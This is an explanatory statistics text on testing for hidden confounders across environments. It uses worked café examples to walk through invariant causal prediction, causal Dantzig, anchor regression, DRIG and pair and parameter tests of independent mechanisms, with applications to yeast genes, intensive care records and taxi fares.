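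The yeast experiments from the earlier sections allow the method to be tested on real data. They measured activity levels for 6,170 genes and include many samples that each lack one gene. If the method named gene A as a cause of gene B, the researchers checked the sample without gene A, which they had held back. They counted the prediction as correct if the activity of gene B fell in the top or bottom 1 per cent of its usual range. By this standard, random guesses would be right 9.2 per cent of the time.

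The researchers first used a standard prediction method to choose ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested sets of up to three. Because they expected hidden variables and curved relations to violate the assumptions for many genes, they discarded a gene's models and made no prediction for it if even the best-fitting set had a p-value of 0.1 or less. The method then made eight predictions that the researchers could check against the deletion data, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four of eight right at most once in a thousand attempts. Each competing method got only one or two of its eight strongest predictions right.

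Eight predictions are a small sample, and the evidence for the rule is mixed. With the faster test, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the number of predictions from eight to 21 but the number of correct ones only from six to nine. The 13 extra predictions came from genes for which no set of predictors fitted well, so their low success rate is what one would expect if a poor fit in every set is a sign of a faulty model. With the slower test, however, loosening the threshold raised the success rate, from three of four predictions to six of seven. Other causes, such as noise, could also explain some of the failures.

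### Reducing the number of sets

The number of predictor sets doubles with every added predictor and exceeds a billion when there are 30. Peters and colleagues test the smallest sets first, so that they can stop as soon as the empty set passes or two sets that pass share no predictors. Raising an alarm still requires testing every set, because all of them must be rejected.

Limiting the size of the sets reduces the number of tests. In the yeast study, testing sets of at most three of the ten candidates took 176 tests per run instead of 1,024. Choosing the candidates beforehand saves even more tests, but it weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, provided the selection keeps all the true causes with probability 1 − α. If the selection drops a true cause, the analyst has created a hidden variable, and a later alarm may come from the selection step rather than from the system being studied.

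### Causal Dantzig

In 2019, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced causal Dantzig, an estimator that avoids the search. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the estimator requires only that the average of X(Y − bX) be the same in every environment, not that the remainder Y − bX be unrelated to X. A steady confounder adds the same amount to that average in every environment, so subtracting one environment's average from another's cancels its contribution.

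The two cafés from the first section show how this works. At the first café, the average of T² is 2 and the average of T × S is 4. At the second, whose manager pays less attention to the weather, they are 4 and 6. The condition is therefore

4 − 2b = 6 − 4b

which gives b = 1, the true value of £10 per table. Neither café's own regression slope, 2 or 1.5, was correct, and nobody had to record the temperature.

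The estimator assumes that the whole system is linear and that the environments act by adding independent disturbances to the predictors. It fails in the same way as the weak test if the environment acts on the hidden variable. Suppose the second café has an attentive manager but more changeable weather, so that W has variance 2. The averages of X² and XY there are 3 and 7, and the condition 4 − 2b = 7 − 3b gives b = 3. In Systems 1 and 3, these averages don't differ between environments, so the condition holds for every b and can't determine the slope. An analyst would also have to require that the remainders have equal averages, which leads back to slopes of 1 and 3.

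### A Bayesian model of the confounding

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, criticise invariant causal prediction for assuming that hidden confounders are absent and for its growing number of tests. They make the same complaint about the assumption in two Bayesian versions of the method from that year. Their alternative treats the confounding as a quantity to estimate. For one predictor, the model within an environment is

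Y = βX + K(X − μ) + noise

where μ is the average of X in that environment. The coefficient β is the causal effect, and K measures how much the hidden confounder adds to the slope. The two can be separated because β affects the average of Y and K does not.

Where E = +1 in System 1, X averages 1 and the fitted line is Y = 2X − 1. This equals X + (X − 1), which correctly gives β = 1 and K = 1. In System 3 the line is Y = 2X + 1, which equals 3X − (X − 1) and gives β = 3. This estimate is wrong because the model requires the unexplained part of the target to average zero in each environment, and in System 3 it averages +2 or −2.

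With a single predictor X, one environment is enough if the average of X is not zero. One dataset can't reveal a confounder by itself, so the extra information comes from the assumption that the target averages zero when the predictor does. If sales have an unknown baseline, the analyst needs a second environment. With several predictors, the lists of predictor averages from the different environments must span all the dimensions, so there must be at least as many environments as predictors.

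The Bayesian form handles near-failures of this condition better than other estimators, which become unstable as the environments' averages approach each other. Its posterior distribution for β, which combines the data with the prior assumptions, instead moves back towards the prior. An analyst who sees little difference between the posterior and the prior therefore knows that the environments contained little information about the effect. In simulations with four sample sizes and three numbers of predictors, García Meixide and Ríos Insua found that their intervals contained the true value about as often as stated.

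### Mixed-integer optimisation

Zhang and colleagues still search over sets, but much faster and with more sensitivity. They start from a weakness in the test that compares pooled residuals. Let Y = X₁ + ε, and let X₂ = X₁ + U be a noisy copy of the real cause. In one environment X₁ has variance 1 and U has variance 4, and in the other these are reversed. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a slope of 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. But the pooled regression has a slope of 0.5, and its residuals have mean 0 and the same variance in both environments. The test therefore accepts both {X₁} and {X₂}. Their intersection is empty, so the method misses the real cause, although its guarantee still holds.

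The two cafés show a milder case. With 100 days from each, the slopes of 2 and 1.5 differ by about three standard errors. The pooled residuals have variances of about 3.2 and 4.1, and chance alone would produce a ratio at least that far from 1 more than one time in five. An analyst who ran only the pooled test on this much data would probably not detect that temperature is missing.

Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a separate regression in each environment and score each set of predictors by the sum of the squared differences in coefficients and residual variance between environments. A score of zero means perfect stability. To test whether predictor k is a cause, their method finds the set with the lowest score among those that leave k out. If even that score is higher than sampling error can explain, every stable set must contain k. The method runs one search per predictor and tests each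 result at significance level α/p, where p is the number of predictors. Its error guarantee holds when samples are large.

The searches use mixed-integer optimisation, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each predictor is in the set. The solver discards groups of sets when a bound shows that none of them can beat the best set found so far, so it can prove that it has found the best set without scoring them all. A faster, approximate search adds or removes one predictor at a time.

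This way of testing fails when a hidden confounder makes every set of predictors unstable. For each predictor, the best set that leaves it out is then unstable too, so the method classifies every predictor as a cause, including irrelevant ones. Peters and colleagues avoid this by reporting no causes when no set is stable. An analyst who uses the faster method should first check whether any set is stable.

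Zhang and colleagues also provide an estimator that returns a complete set of predictors. This is useful when, for example, X₁ and X₃ cause the target, X₂ causes X₃, and the environments change X₁ and X₂ but not the mechanism for X₃. Both {X₁, X₃} and {X₁, X₂} are stable. Only X₁ belongs to every stable set, so it is the only confirmed cause. But {X₁} is not stable by itself, so it would make a poor world model. The estimator instead searches for a set that is both stable and accurate, which favours {X₁, X₃}. Unlike the list of confirmed causes, the estimator's set can include false causes when the environments are too alike.

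In simulations with ten predictors and 500 observations per environment, the tests identified more true causes than invariant causal prediction and kept errors below 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also used a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device whose causal structure is known. The target was an infrared reading with 11 candidate predictors, five of which were real causes: three colour settings of the light source and the angles of two polarising filters. They used up to ten environments of 1,000 observations each. Given enough environments, the estimator best balanced finding causes against avoiding false ones. The tests found fewer causes but made fewer mistakes. A competing method based on neural networks ran for more than 1,000 seconds and found none of the causes. The angles have a nonlinear effect on the reading, so the linear method worked despite at least some departure from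 its assumptions.

All of this assumes that no confounder is hidden. To allow for hidden confounders, Zhang and colleagues replace the score with the condition behind causal Dantzig. This version looks for coefficients that keep the average of X(Y − bX) similar across environments, predict the target well and use few predictors. In 200 simulated runs with two hidden variables and four true causes, it had the smallest errors and recovered the exact set of causes more often than causal Dantzig. The simulated environments changed only the noise of recorded variables, as the method requires, so the runs didn't test environments that act on a hidden variable.

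Under confounding, rewarding good prediction also pulls the estimated slope away from the causal one, because the causal slope is not the one that predicts best. For the two cafés, with equal numbers of days and a weight w on the stability condition, the estimated slope is 1 + 2/(3 + 4w). With w = 0 this is the pooled regression slope of 5/3. With w = 10 it is about 1.05, and it reaches the true value of 1 only in the limit as w goes to infinity.

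## Comparing regression fits that give environment differences more or less weight

For the two cafés, the estimated value of a table moved from the ordinary regression slope towards the causal slope as the weight on stability grew. Anchor regression also has an adjustable weight. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (*Anchor regression*, 2019) designed it mainly to make predictions that hold up when conditions change, but comparing its fits at different weights also tests for hidden confounders.

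An anchor is an observed variable that affects the system without being affected by it. It is often the environment label, as in the examples below, but can also be a measured quantity.

### Splitting the prediction error

For a candidate slope b, anchor regression splits the residual Y − bX in two. One part is what a linear regression on the anchor would predict, which for environment labels is the average residual in each environment. The other part is how far each observation's residual lies from that average. After centring X and Y so that their overall averages are zero, the method chooses the b that minimises

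average of (residual − its environment's mean residual)² + γ × average of (environment's mean residual)²

The weight γ (gamma) can be zero or any positive number. At γ = 0, differences between environments do not count, and the fit gives the slope within environments. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual squared error, which gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the mean residuals dominate, and in the limit the fit becomes the instrumental-variable estimate, which relies only on differences between environments. Bühlmann describes the penalty as pushing the residuals towards zero correlation with the anchor.

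The computation needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst splits each value of X and Y into its environment's average and its deviation from that average, multiplies the average by √γ, adds the two parts and runs least squares on the results. With γ = 4, a day with three extra tables in a group that averages one has a deviation of 2, so its value becomes 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial data from a more strongly disturbed system. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals the software prints for this regression are not valid. They also advise giving every environment equal weight when the sizes differ a lot, because a few large environments can otherwise dominate the penalty.

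Economists had been using the same family of estimators, called K-class estimators, since the 1950s to estimate causal effects with instruments. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) gives the K-class parameter as κ = (γ − 1)/γ for γ ≥ 1. Ordinary least squares therefore has κ = 0, and the instrumental-variable estimate has κ = 1.

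### The path in the three example systems

With a single predictor, the fitted slope is

slope = (C within + γ × C between) / (V within + γ × V between)

where C is the covariance of X and Y and V is the variance of X. The "within" values hold the environment fixed, and the "between" values use only the environment averages. In System 1, C and V are 4 and 2 within environments, as before, and both 1 between them, because the averages of X and Y are ±1. The slope is therefore (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The same calculation for the other two systems gives:

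| | Slope | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | Very large γ | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1: confounder stays the same | (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) | 2 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1 | 1 |
| System 2: hidden cause unrelated to X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System 3: environment moves the confounder | (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ) | 2 | 2.33 | 2.71 | 3 | 1 |

Each path has the within-environment slope at one end and the between-environment slope at the other, both from the second section, and every fit in between is a weighted average of the two. The slope changes along the path in the two systems that have a hidden confounder and stays constant in System 2, which has none.

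### When the two ends of the path agree

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call coefficients anchor stable if they are the same for every γ. Comparing the fit at γ = 0 with the limit for very large γ is enough to check this, because if those two are equal, all the fits in between are equal too. Under the right assumptions, anchor stability means that no hidden confounder links X and Y and that the coefficients are causal effects. In that case the prediction error also stays constant however far the system shifts in the directions the anchor moves it.

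The result needs four assumptions:

- Linearity: all mechanisms are linear and free of feedback loops, and the anchor acts by adding to the variables it influences.
- Linear faithfulness: a partial correlation is zero only where the causal diagram implies it.
- An anchor for every predictor: each predictor has at least one anchor that acts on it directly.
- Projectability: some choice of coefficients makes the part of the residual that the anchor explains exactly zero.

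The faithfulness assumption rules out coincidences like the one in the second section that made both slopes equal 2. In that example, the path would be flat at twice the true effect.

The requirement that an anchor act on every predictor is easier to violate by accident. The two original cafés had the same average number of tables and the same average sales. The penalty is therefore zero for every b, and the path is flat at 5/3, although the true effect is 1. It is worth checking that the average of each predictor differs between environments before interpreting agreement between the fits, because an analyst who skipped this check would read the flat path as proof that nothing was hidden.

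Projectability depends on the number of environments. With one predictor and two environments, a suitable slope always exists if the average of X differs, since a line can pass through any two pairs of X and Y averages. With three environments, the three pairs must lie on one line; otherwise no slope can give all the environments the same mean residual. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the limit for large γ is an invariant prediction only when such a solution exists. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that projectability, unlike many assumptions in causal inference, can be tested on data. In a linear system, a clear failure means that the environment affects Y at least partly by a route other than the recorded predictors.

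In a finite sample the estimates at the two ends never match exactly, so the analyst needs a standard error for the gap. Resampling the data within environments and refitting both ends would give an approximate one. The p-values from the transformed regression are invalid and can't be used for this. With 100 observations per environment, the gap of 1 in System 1 is between five and six standard errors.

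Splitting the data into many small environments causes a different problem, because each environment's mean residual then contains sampling noise, which the fit penalizes as if it were a real difference. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that with equally sized environments of n observations each, the effective weight cannot rise much above n, however large γ is. If the data of System 1 came in many groups of ten days, the path would stop near 14/12, or about 1.17, instead of reaching 1. The two ends of the path would look closer together than they are, which makes a confounder easier to miss.

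Rothenhäusler and colleagues applied a weaker form of the idea to human gene activity in 13 tissues. For each of 200 randomly chosen genes, they ranked its associations with all other genes by the smallest magnitude each coefficient reached as γ went from 0 to 1. The anchors were measured covariates such as sex, the genotyping platform and statistical estimates of background variation. The 20 top-ranked associations from one tissue reappeared in the top ranks of other tissues more often than those found with the lasso, a standard method for regressions with many predictors. But the comparison measured only replication, so it could not detect a confounder that acted the same way in every tissue. Some of the anchors were also not strictly independent of the system, because the researchers computed them partly from the same data.

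### What a disagreement can mean

A path that moves has several possible explanations even if all the mechanisms are linear. Suppose there is no hidden variable, but the environment acts directly on sales, for example because one group of branches charges higher prices:

X := E + N₁ and Y := X + 2E + N₂

The slope is (1 + 3γ)/(1 + γ), which rises from 1 at γ = 0 toward 3 as γ grows. Here the fit at γ = 0 is correct, whereas in System 1 the correct slope was at the large-γ end, and in System 3 no value of γ gave it. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the change in slope alone which end to trust.

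The slope also changes with γ if the supposed cause is really an effect. Let X be the day's tips, with Y := N₂ and X := E + Y + N₁. The slope is then 1/(2 + γ), which falls from 1/2 at γ = 0 toward 0 as γ grows, although there is again no hidden variable. For a single predictor that the anchor influences, Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the slopes at the two extremes of γ are equal and nonzero only if the anchor affects X, X affects Y and there are no other arrows or confounders. Different slopes rule out that simple diagram but don't identify which extra arrow is responsible.

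A curved mechanism can also make the slope change with γ. In one of Londschien's examples, there is no hidden confounder, the target equals 0.1X³ plus noise, and the average X ranges from 0 to 4 across environments. The slope is 1.9 at γ = 0 and 1.74 at the other end of the γ range, because the best-fitting line for a curve depends on which variation in X the regression uses. With enough data, such a gap would be statistically significant even without a hidden confounder, so an analyst should also plot the residuals against X to look for a curve.

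Replicating the estimate does not show that it is correct either. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficients for very large γ stay the same in a new dataset if the mechanisms are unchanged and the environments again shift the system in the same directions. In System 3, another set of warm and cool towns would again give a slope of 3, which is three times the true effect.

### Using changes in spread as well as averages

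The path is flat at the two cafés because the method uses only differences in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to differences in variance with DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). DRIG takes the environment with the smallest disturbances as a reference and penalises the extra prediction error in the others. If the environments differ only in their averages, DRIG is identical to anchor regression.

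The first café, with its attentive manager, is the natural reference. For a slope b its mean squared error is 11 − 8b + 2b², and the error at the second café is larger by 2(1 − b)². Giving both cafés equal weight, DRIG minimises

11 − 8b + 2b² + γ(1 − b)²

which gives a slope of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This is the same path from 2 to 1 that anchor regression follows in System 1, so DRIG does detect the missing temperature. With two environments its limit for very large γ is the causal Dantzig estimate, so it too goes wrong when the environments act on the hidden variable.

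*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of a reference environment and a linear causal model. Its estimator needs two environments and finite variances, and combines the average error with a penalty based on how the squares and products of the variables differ between the two environments. In the café example, the estimator's slope moves from 5/3 to 1. Under these weaker assumptions, the guarantee covers only prediction. For the limit to be the causal effect, Berarducci and colleagues also require the target's average given its causes, and the average product of each predictor and the causal residual, to be the same in both environments.

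### Protection against shifts of limited size

The weight γ has an exact meaning for prediction. Suppose that head office tells every branch in System 1 to put out t more tables than the weather warrants, so that X := t + H + N₁. The mean squared error of a slope b is then

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)²t²

Anchor regression minimises the same expression with γ in place of t², so the penalised error equals the largest error that a shift of up to √γ tables can cause.

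Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues extends this to any linear system of their kind. It covers every shift v that satisfies

vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

where A is the anchor, the matrix M records how strongly A moves each variable, and ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In other words, the theorem covers shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the system, up to √γ times their typical size in the data. The proof is short. The residual is a sum of a noise part and a shift part, which are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up. Multiplying the shift by √γ multiplies its average square by γ.

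The table gives the mean squared error in System 1 for four fits:

| Fit | Slope | No shift | Shift of 2 tables | Shift of 4 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Very large γ | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal slope has the same error at every shift. When there is no shift, that error is the largest of all the fits, because the causal slope doesn't use the number of tables as evidence about the weather. Its error is smaller than that of the fit with γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5 tables. An intermediate slope is therefore better than the true effect for forecasting under moderate shifts.

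The theorem also permits the anchor to act on hidden variables and on the target itself, which an instrument must not do. In System 3 the anchor moves the weather, so the guarantee covers changes in the weather. The slope of 3 keeps an error of 5 however warm the town becomes, while the error of the true slope grows as 5 + 4t² for t degrees of extra warmth. If the owner puts out t extra tables instead, the error of the slope of 3 grows and the error of the true slope stays constant. The theorem does not cover this change, because no branch in the data received extra tables for reasons unrelated to the weather, and the guarantee excludes directions that the anchor never moved. Yang and colleagues therefore treat protection along the observed directions and recovery of the causal effect as separate results, the second of which needs further conditions.

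### Choosing the weight

An analyst who only wants to detect a confounder can compare the fits at the two ends of the path without choosing γ. To make predictions, the analyst must choose γ, and the theorem is a reason to base that choice on the expected size of future shifts. If future shifts might be twice as large as those in the data, γ should be 4.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also link γ to how often large prediction errors are acceptable. If the predictors, target and anchor are jointly normal, minimising the 95th percentile of the error across values of the anchor requires a γ of about 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For other distributions, they recommend cross-validation that holds out whole environments. The analyst picks a percentile, fits the model on some environments for a range of γ values, and keeps the γ with the lowest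 error at that percentile on the held-out environments.

One test of this procedure used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with the day as the anchor and temperature, apparent temperature, humidity and wind speed as predictors. A γ of about 0.35 gave the lowest 5th percentile of the daily error. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile, which was 10 per cent better than with ordinary least squares. The procedure assumes that future days will differ from one another in much the same way as past days did.

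*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2020) uses a statistical test to choose how much weight to give environment differences. Its estimator, PULSE, stays as close to ordinary least squares as it can without the test rejecting the hypothesis that the residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor. If the test rejects every possible coefficient, PULSE warns that the model may be wrong, so it is also a detection tool. However, the warning can't occur with one predictor and two environments whose averages of X differ, because some slope always equalises the mean residuals. PULSE would therefore return a slope without a warning in Systems 1 and 3.

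### Predictions for unfamiliar intensive care units

The largest application so far is in medicine, where a hidden confounder is easy to imagine. Doctors give blood-pressure drugs to the sickest patients, so the drugs are associated with higher mortality, and how strongly depends on each hospital's treatment policy. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. With the database label as the anchor, they trained models on some databases and tested them on others, using linear anchor regression and a new version built from decision trees, which has no comparable guarantee.

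One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With the tree-based version, a γ above 1 reduced the squared error by around 1 per cent for four of the databases and by around 3 per cent for a Chinese children's hospital, whose data differed most from the training data. The linear version reduced the error by 1 to 3 per cent for three databases, including the children's hospital.

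These percentages look small, so Londschien and colleagues also estimated how many local patients a model trained from scratch would need to match each result. For several databases, the best choice of γ roughly doubled that number. For the children's hospital, however, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched any of the models trained elsewhere.

These figures are for a good choice of γ, which was difficult to make in advance. Cross-validation over the training databases usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most dissimilar hospitals. In the linear models, the best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty against overfitting. When that penalty was ten times stronger, the best γ was about ten times smaller. Some databases were also inherently harder to predict than others, and these differences in error were much larger than the improvement from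 anchor regression. The hospital with the largest error was therefore not necessarily the one whose data had shifted the most.

The method improved some predictions even when the anchor was the patient's diagnosis codes, which hospitals typically assign at the end of a stay. The patient's condition influences those codes, so they break the rule that the system must not affect the anchor. Using anchor stability to test for confounders still requires that rule, because grouping patients by diagnosis codes could create differences even in a complete model, as sorting the café's days by tips could.

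### Rare shifts

Ordinary anchor regression averages the squared mean residuals over all environments, so a large shift in a few of them has little influence unless γ is large. One of Londschien's examples has two predictors. In 90 per cent of the data, the environment shifts the first predictor by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10 per cent it shifts the second by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for each predictor, so protecting against the rare shift, whose square is 9, requires a γ of at least 10. But a γ that large also protects against shifts of 3 in the first predictor, which never shifts by more than 1, and this unneeded protection makes predictions worse in the common environments.

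Londschien replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst cases, here the fraction α of environments with the largest squared mean residuals. With α = 0.1, a γ of 1 is enough to cover the rare shift in the example. Because the penalty depends on mean residuals rather than total error, it does not give an environment more weight just because it is noisy, which matters for data like the hospital records.

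Londschien used the method to predict total taxi fares in New York, fitting it to about six million trips from July 2019 with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were about 203,000 trips from April 2020, during the first months of the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while leaving the average error about the same. This held for linear models, decision trees and neural networks, although the guarantee applies only to the linear version.

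The same change might help an analyst looking for a hidden variable. If only one hospital in 50 has an unusual treatment policy, its mean residual hardly affects the ordinary penalty at moderate γ, whereas a small α would give that hospital most of the weight. But estimates that depend on few environments are less precise. In Londschien's calculations, the variance rose sharply as α fell from 1 to 0.1 with γ held fixed. When shifts follow a normal distribution, ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ gives the same fit with less sampling error.

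## Testing whether several mechanisms shift together

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression assume that the target's own mechanism stays the same in every environment. If it differs, for example because one group of cafés has higher prices, the difference can look like the effect of a hidden confounder. The assumption is often hard to defend, because prices, nursing standards and customers' tastes differ between most real environments. Several newer methods instead allow every mechanism to change between environments and look for changes that coincide.

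### Independent mechanisms

These methods assume that causal mechanisms are independent of one another, rather than that the target mechanism stays fixed. Karlsson and Krijthe split this principle into two parts: knowing one mechanism gives no information about another, and changing one does not alter another. At the cafés, knowing how a manager decides on tables would give no information about how customers respond to them, and replacing the manager would not change how customers respond.

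The principle applies to true mechanisms, which include every direct cause. If a common cause is missing from the data, the analyst sees only apparent mechanisms, which can shift together. Suppose the weather at the first café becomes more changeable, so that the variance of W rises from 1 to 2, and nothing else changes. Without temperature records, the analyst sees the variance of T rise from 2 to 3 and the slope of S on T rise from 2 to 7/3. One change in the weather therefore looks like two, one in the manager's behavior and one in the customers'. Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024) motivate their method in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts* with the same kind of example, a hidden cause whose variance changes.

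A steady confounder can also produce a double shift, as it did at the two original cafés, where the variance of T and the slope of S on T both differed.

Prices and table policy might both differ between two branches by chance, so the evidence has to come from a pattern across many environments.

### One patient's treatment and another's outcome

Karlsson and Krijthe describe the data with a hierarchical model. Independent random draws first set the mechanisms of each environment, one each for the treatment T, the outcome Y, the recorded common causes C and a possible hidden variable. Those mechanisms then generate all the observations in that environment. If the environments are hospitals, two patients at the same hospital are statistically related because the same mechanisms generated their data.

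Suppose Ann and Beth are patients at the same hospital, and the analyst ignores which hospital it is. Whether Beth received the drug is a clue to how freely the hospital prescribes it. If there are no hidden variables, this clue does not help predict Ann's outcome once the analyst knows Ann's treatment and both patients' recorded characteristics. The prescribing policy affects Ann only through her own treatment, and by assumption it is unrelated to how well patients there respond.

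Now suppose that doctors give the drug to sicker patients and nobody records how sick they are. If some hospitals have sicker patients than others and Beth received the drug, this hospital probably has sicker patients, so Ann is probably sicker too. Suppose instead that patients are equally sick everywhere but hospitals have different policies for giving the drug. If Beth went without it, this hospital probably reserves it for severe cases, so Ann, who did receive it, is probably a severe case.

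The theorem turns this into a testable condition. For two different people i and j in the same environment, a hidden confounder of T and Y exists if and only if

Tⱼ and Yᵢ are dependent, given Tᵢ, Cᵢ and Cⱼ

The proof checks the condition in each of the 40 causal diagrams that the assumptions allow. The assumptions are that every environment has the same diagram, that the outcome does not influence the treatment, that the mechanisms vary independently, and that separate influences do not cancel exactly. The test loses its power only if both the treatment mechanism and the distribution of the hidden variable are the same in every environment. If the analyst has no recorded common causes and does not know whether T affects Y or the reverse, the test needs a second condition, which is that Tⱼ and Yᵢ are also dependent given Yⱼ.

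The example systems show how large the signal is. Imagine many branches, half with E = +1 and half with E = −1, and take two days, i and j, from each. In System 1, X has a variance of 3 over all branches and days, and its values on two days at the same branch have a covariance of 1 because they share E. Yᵢ has a covariance of 5 with Xᵢ and 1 with Xⱼ. Regressing Yᵢ on both therefore means solving 3a + b = 5 and a + 3b = 1, which gives a = 1.75 and b = −0.25. The same calculation works for the other systems:

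| | Coefficient on the same day's X | Coefficient on the other day's X |
|---|---|---|
| System 1: confounder stays the same | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| System 2: hidden cause unrelated to X | 1 | 0 |
| System 3: environment moves the confounder | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| System 2, with a random price level at each branch | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing hidden, but prices are higher where E = +1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The fourth row shows why this method is useful. Random price levels shift the mechanism for sales, so invariant causal prediction would reject every set of predictors given enough data. With this method, the price levels only add noise, because they are unrelated to the number of tables.

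In the last row, which uses the pricing example from the previous section, the environment increases both tables and prices. The mechanisms are no longer independent, so the test falsely detects a confounder, with a larger coefficient than either real confounder produced.

For linear systems, the other day's coefficient is zero exactly when the slope within environments equals the slope between them. This method, which can be called the pair test, therefore compares the same two slopes as anchor regression, and it fails under the same coincidence that hid the confounder in the second section. Unlike anchor regression, it treats the environments as a random sample when judging the gap between the slopes, so it can allow for independent shifts in the target's mechanism.

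The drawback is that the test's power depends mainly on the number of environments rather than the number of observations. With one pair of days from each branch, the test would need about 170 branches to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the confounder in System 1. Karlsson and Krijthe increase the power by repeating the test on unused pairs until the observations run out, then combining the p-values with Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms.

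In their simulations with yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, detection became more likely as they increased the confounder's effect on the outcome or added environments. More observations per environment also helped, especially when there were many environments. They then removed the confounder and let the outcome's mechanism vary slightly across 500 environments. As this variation grew, a simpler test for whether the distribution of the outcome given the treatment differs between environments produced more false alarms, while the pair test's false alarm rate stayed within its 5 per cent limit.

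Increasing the confounder's effect on the treatment eventually makes detection harder, because one person's treatment then almost reveals the hidden variable by itself and another person's treatment adds little information about it. In the paper's linear example, the bias in the estimated effect also shrinks, so confounders missed for this reason are less harmful.

The Twins experiment used records of American twin births from 1989 to 1991, with the state of birth defining 51 environments. Karlsson and Krijthe used real characteristics, such as the parents' ages and the number of prenatal visits, as confounders, but simulated the treatment and outcome so that they knew the true causal structure. All the differences between states came from the real characteristics. When the researchers hid these characteristics from the test, its signal grew with the bias the characteristics caused. When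 they revealed some of the characteristics, the test detected hidden confounding less often. One hidden confounder was harder to detect after adjusting for four recorded ones than after adjusting for two, probably because tests of conditional independence lose power as they adjust for more variables. When every confounder was recorded, the false alarm rate stayed at about the intended 5 per cent.

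### Comparing fitted models

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, avoid conditional independence tests by comparing fitted coefficients. Their parameter test has three steps:

1. In each environment, fit one regression that predicts the treatment from the recorded covariates and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and covariates.
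2. Calculate the covariance, across environments, between each coefficient of the treatment model and each coefficient of the outcome model. Square these covariances, add them up and take the square root.
3. Refit the models to resampled data 1,000 times, each time shuffling the treatment coefficients between environments. Shuffling breaks any link between the two models, so the results show how large the statistic from step 2 can get by chance. Reject independence at the 5 per cent level if the real statistic exceeds 95 per cent of them.

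The resampling matters because the coefficients are only estimates. When the researchers shuffled without resampling, false alarms went above 5 per cent.

In the example systems, the treatment model has no covariates, so its only coefficient is the average of X, which is E in Systems 1 and 3. The outcome line is Y = 2X − E in System 1 and Y = 2X + E in System 3. As the average number of tables increases, the line's intercept therefore falls in System 1 and rises in System 3. The line does not move in System 2.

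The test would miss the confounder in the example of the two original cafés, even with hundreds of branches like them. The average number of tables is the same at both, so the treatment model's coefficient never changes. The pair test could in principle detect it if its conditional independence test were sensitive to changes in spread.

For a linear model with normal noise, Karlsson and Krijthe prove that a hidden confounder makes the two sets of coefficients dependent if the treatment mechanism's coefficients or the hidden variable's average differ between environments. They compared their two tests on 100 simulated environments of 100 observations each. The table shows how often each test rejected when the outcome's baseline also varied between environments. The direct comparison is the simpler test of whether the outcome given treatment and covariates differs between environments.

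| | False alarms, linear system | False alarms, cubic system | Detection, linear system | Detection, cubic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter test, linear models | 5% | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| Parameter test, cubic models | 6% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Pair test, linear correlation | 4% | 58% | 100% | 43% |
| Pair test, flexible kernel method | 2% | 11% | 70% | 35% |
| Direct comparison, linear correlation | 81% | 68% | 86% | 71% |

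The parameter test was clearly better when the model had the right form. When linear models were fitted to a cubic system, both tests rejected more often without a confounder than with one, so a rejection was not evidence of a confounder. Models that are too flexible do less harm. When the researchers used polynomials of a higher degree than necessary, false alarms stayed low but detection declined, and more observations per environment partly made up for this.

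The comparison uses a corrected version of the pair test because the original code with the kernel method gave false alarms in 28 per cent of runs in one setting. Small errors in the individual p-values had accumulated when Fisher's method combined them. The corrected version calibrates each test by shuffling and uses only the smallest p-value. On the Twins data, again with simulated treatments and outcomes, the parameter test detected hidden confounders more often than the corrected pair test.

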